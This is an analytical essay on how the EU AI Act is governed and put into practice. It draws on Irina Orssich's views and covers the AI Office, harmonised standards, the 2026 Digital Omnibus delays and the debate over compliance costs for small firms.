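The legal scholar Anu Bradford gave the name "Brussels effect" to the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because one product is cheaper to make than two, and governments may pass similar laws. Orssich has not publicly predicted either for the AI Act. She came closest in 2021, when she was asked how far the EU had taken American and Chinese regulation into account. "We're the first ones to have comprehensive regulation", she answered, and added that the EU had drawn positive and negative lessons from what the two countries were doing with AI. The Act was still a draft then, and China brought in binding rules for generative AI in August 2023, a year before the Act entered into force. Those rules are much narrower than the Act, so they don't contradict her claim that the EU was first with comprehensive regulation.

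The final panel at the Trier conference discussed the Brussels effect with scholars from outside Europe. Its two written contributions give little sign that governments are copying the EU. In von Ungern-Sternberg's summary, Margaret Hu, an American law professor, finds that the United States has fallen behind in regulating AI, and I-Ping Wang of National Taipei University describes how China, Japan, Singapore and Taiwan concentrate on promoting the technology and often guide industry through non-binding frameworks. One exception elsewhere in Asia is South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, which puts special duties on "high-impact" AI, a category that resembles the EU's high-risk systems.

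There is better evidence that companies adapt. Most of the signatories that Soares names are American, and they accepted a European code they could have refused. Their signatures don't show whether they behave differently outside Europe. A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it worldwide has tested it for every customer, but it can label generated images for European users alone.

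The EU's conduct in 2026 suggests that it does not expect imitation to be enough. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Brussels is renewing its push for a global AI pact after failing to win over President Trump. His administration criticises EU digital rules, and when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. The Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress in November has given Brussels some hope, although Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that talks with Congress would take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, arguing that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to recur.

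## How does she say the Act should be put into practice?

About half of Orssich's short chapter in Raue and colleagues concerns how the EU is to carry out the Act. She describes a "two-tiered governance system", in which national authorities enforce the rules for AI systems and the EU governs general-purpose models. If a small German firm built a recruitment tool on an American company's language model, a German authority would supervise the tool and the AI Office the model. She gives no reason for the split, but an obvious one is that general-purpose models are few and sold in every member state, whereas AI systems are numerous and often local.

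By her account, the AI Office has these tasks under the Act:

- helping member states apply the law in the same way, by setting up advisory bodies and supporting the exchange of information
- developing tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models, and deciding which of them pose systemic risk
- drawing up codes of practice with AI developers, scientists and other experts
- investigating possible infringements, if necessary by evaluating a model, and asking providers to correct them
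- preparing guidelines and the secondary rules that the Act lets the Commission adopt

She adds that the Office should foster innovation and promote the EU's approach to AI abroad. This means the Office both promotes and polices AI, which she does not discuss.

The division of work was always a little less clear-cut than she describes. The original Article 75 already let the AI Office monitor an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying model. The 2026 amendment makes the Office the only supervisor of such systems, with exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and some systems that police, border authorities and banks provide. It also gives the Office sole charge of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If the American company in the example sold its own recruitment tool, the AI Office would supervise both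 the tool and the model, but a national authority would still supervise employers who used the tool. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

### Why standards matter so much

Orssich writes that standards will "play a key role" because they can give a presumption of conformity. A company that follows the right standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show otherwise.

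Orssich explained the practical reason for using standards in a Stiftung Neue Verantwortung conversation in June 2021. She said companies should have concrete technical requirements rather than having to "look into some abstract wording". For example, the Act requires a provider's training data to be sufficiently representative. A standard can specify which groups to compare and how large a gap is acceptable, which the Act does not.

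Lorenz said companies had discussed such standards at ISO, the international standards body, since about 2016, while the European bodies were only beginning to write ones that reflected European rights and values. Orssich answered that Europeans had taken part in the ISO discussions too, and that standardisers already had "tremendous experience" in some fields, such as biometrics. The late start mattered because unfinished standards later became a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

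The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, that the process begins when the Commission asks one or more of three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard. CEN and CENELEC lead the work for the AI Act, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes a draft and opens an enquiry, in which national standards bodies and other interested parties can comment. A formal vote and then publication normally follow.

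A published standard has no legal effect under the Act by itself. The Commission first checks whether the standard reflects the law accurately, according to its *General FAQ*. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, and the presumption of conformity begins. Orssich says standards count "if adopted by the Commission", which is a reasonable abbreviation, although the Commission approves a reference to the standard and does not adopt the standard itself.

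In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided, as an exceptional measure to save time, that a standard can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The committee then deals with any comments in the next version, so a fault that someone notices during the enquiry may remain in the first version.

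The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI must have. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026, and according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took legal effect on 14 October, after a Commission decision. Other standards are well behind. The risk management standard was still a draft in May 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, on event logging, is planned for publication on 30 May 2027. If the Commission again takes about three months for its review, the logging standard will take full legal effect only three months before the duties for listed uses begin.

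### What a company does without a standard

The duties apply from their legal date whether or not a standard exists. Without one, a company has to work out what Articles 9 to 15 require, choose its methods, and document why they are good enough. It may use draft or international standards, but following these gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission can also fill a gap with "common specifications", its own technical rules, which have the same legal effect as a harmonised standard.

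Without a standard, some companies also need an outside inspection. Certain EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI may do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation officially approved to test products. Providers of biometric systems face a similar choice. The provider of a recruitment tool assesses its own system whether or not there is a standard, but without one it can be less sure that an authority will agree with the result.

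### The AI Pact and help for small firms

Orssich presents the AI Pact as the way for companies to prepare before the deadlines. The Commission launched it in May 2023, when Parliament and Council were still amending the law. Under the Pact, the AI Office holds seminars on applying the Act, and companies voluntarily pledge to start meeting the Act's requirements early. A pledge may help a company find its problems early, but it gives no presumption of conformity. Companies that aimed for the August 2026 deadline for listed high-risk uses then saw it postponed by sixteen months, which also rewarded those that had waited.

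In 2021 she had listed other kinds of help. She did not want rules that were easy for companies with "an army of lawyers" and too complicated for everyone else. Small firms would be able to test AI with the regulator in regulatory sandboxes. They could also get advice from digital innovation hubs, a network of regional centres that would hold roadshows outside the big cities. If a Romanian company could not find the right expertise at home, she said, it could talk to someone in Italy or Germany.

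Part of this help is also late. The Act required every member state to have a sandbox running by August 2026, but the amendment extended the deadline to 2 August 2027. The amendment also lets the AI Office open an EU-level sandbox, with priority for smaller companies.

### Her timetable and the Digital Omnibus

Orssich writes that the Act would be "fully applicable" two years after it entered into force, with some exceptions. Her dates were correct when she wrote.

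| Rules | Date in her chapter | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans, definitions, AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but two new bans apply from 2 December 2026 |
| Governance, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Her chapter mistakenly places the regulated products in Annex II. The adopted law lists them in Annex I, as she correctly says two pages earlier. The 2021 proposal listed them in Annex II, so the reference is probably left over from that draft.

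The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. The delay affects, for example, AI that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications (Euronews, *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025). Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that member states had been slow to name their supervisory authorities and that the standards were late. The European Union gives the same reasons in the amendment's preamble, and adds that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

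Parliament and Council agreed on most of the text quickly, but not on regulated products. Parliament wanted to move some or all of the product laws to Section B of Annex I, where most of the Act does not apply directly. Almost every government opposed this, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note on the negotiations. After a trilogue failed on 28 April, the Council's presidency asked the governments which further concessions they could accept. Two of the options were to let the Commission switch off AI Act duties that duplicate a product law and to move only machinery to Section B. The final law includes both.

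Parliament approved the result on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for listed uses.

It also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it designed the system for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and it has not taken adequate precautions. Other changes reduce the burden on companies. All small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies, not just the very smallest, may run a simplified quality management system. Somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps, get simplified documentation and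 lower maximum fines. Developers and users of any AI system may now process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

### Objections to the delay

Amnesty International called the Commission's wider omnibus package an unprecedented rollback of digital protections that would benefit business, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Bridging the Atlantic*. IAPP's *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting* reports that even before the proposal, some members of the European Parliament doubted that it made sense to simplify a law the EU had barely begun to apply. The Commission answered that it wanted companies to understand the rules and be able to apply them. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the industry group DIGITALEUROPE called the delay necessary but the other amendments too modest.

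There was a good case for some delay, because in November 2025 providers had no finished standard to follow and, in several countries, no authority to answer to. But under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool that first goes on sale in October 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, although under the old timetable it would have had to meet them from the start. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

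The critics largely won on registration. The Commission had proposed that providers relying on the exemption in Article 6(3) no longer have to register their systems in the EU's public database. The EU's data protection authorities advised against this because it would weaken accountability, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. The legislators kept the duty in a simpler form. Orssich had defended the database in 2021 as a minimum of transparency that would help people know what to do if something went wrong.

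There is no known public statement by Orssich on the Omnibus.

### Can companies check themselves?

David Restrepo Amariles, who teaches AI and law at HEC Paris, and Aurore Troussel argue in the Trier volume that the Act relies heavily on self-assessment. They call its method meta-regulation, in which the state requires companies to set up their own internal rules and then supervises how they do it. The provider of a recruitment tool, for example, identifies the tool's risks, decides which are acceptable and tests the result.

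They warn that under this approach companies may misread the law or deliberately evade it, and that two companies may judge the same threat to fundamental rights differently. They also warn that authorities that leave the technical work to industry may never build up enough expertise to challenge it.

The two authors give much of the reply themselves. Companies know their own systems best, and no authority could inspect every system before sale. The Act also differs from voluntary self-regulation because its duties are compulsory and breaking them can bring substantial fines. They call the framework promising, but say its success depends on companies cooperating and regulators continuing to learn.

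This defence works only if the authorities check afterwards, and the EU has been slowest on that part. Standards would help because an inspector could compare a company's tests with an agreed method instead of arguing about what the law means. They would not remove the conflict of interest, since companies also help to write them. Orssich has not publicly addressed the risk that their involvement makes the standards lenient.

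### Do the costs hold back small firms?

Bryson disputes the claim that regulation is holding Europe back. She accepts that compliance costs money and that inexperienced companies are terrified of getting it wrong, and she wants governments to advise them. But companies in other sectors have told her that the GDPR costs them very little compared with their own industry's rules. She sees the AI Act as just ordinary product law applied to software, and thinks a software company should be responsible for its components in the same way a builder is responsible for bad concrete.

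She also argues that common rules create a larger market. Unpublished work by a student of hers suggests that the benefit of a single EU-wide data protection law far exceeded the cost of compliance, even for small firms. In a 2021 study, she and Helena Malikova counted companies with at least two patents in a category that covers much of AI. They found that Europe was roughly level with China in both the number of patents and the companies' market value.

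Her evidence makes it doubtful that digital regulation has crippled European technology, but it has little bearing on the AI Act. The GDPR is a different kind of law, and the patent figures are from 2019, before the Commission proposed the Act. The figures also show the United States ahead of the rest of the world combined, which a critic of regulation could cite just as easily. Bryson attributes part of that lead to American dominance of financial markets and suspects that some of it is a bubble.

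Small firms have a more specific complaint than the general one Orssich answers. Much of the cost of a risk management system or a technical file is the same whether a company sells ten licences or ten thousand, so it is a heavier burden for the smaller seller. Orssich opposes exempting small firms because their systems carry the same risks. That justifies giving people the same protection from those systems, but it doesn't justify requiring the same paperwork. The amendment follows this distinction by simplifying the documents and management systems for smaller companies while keeping the requirements for the AI system itself.
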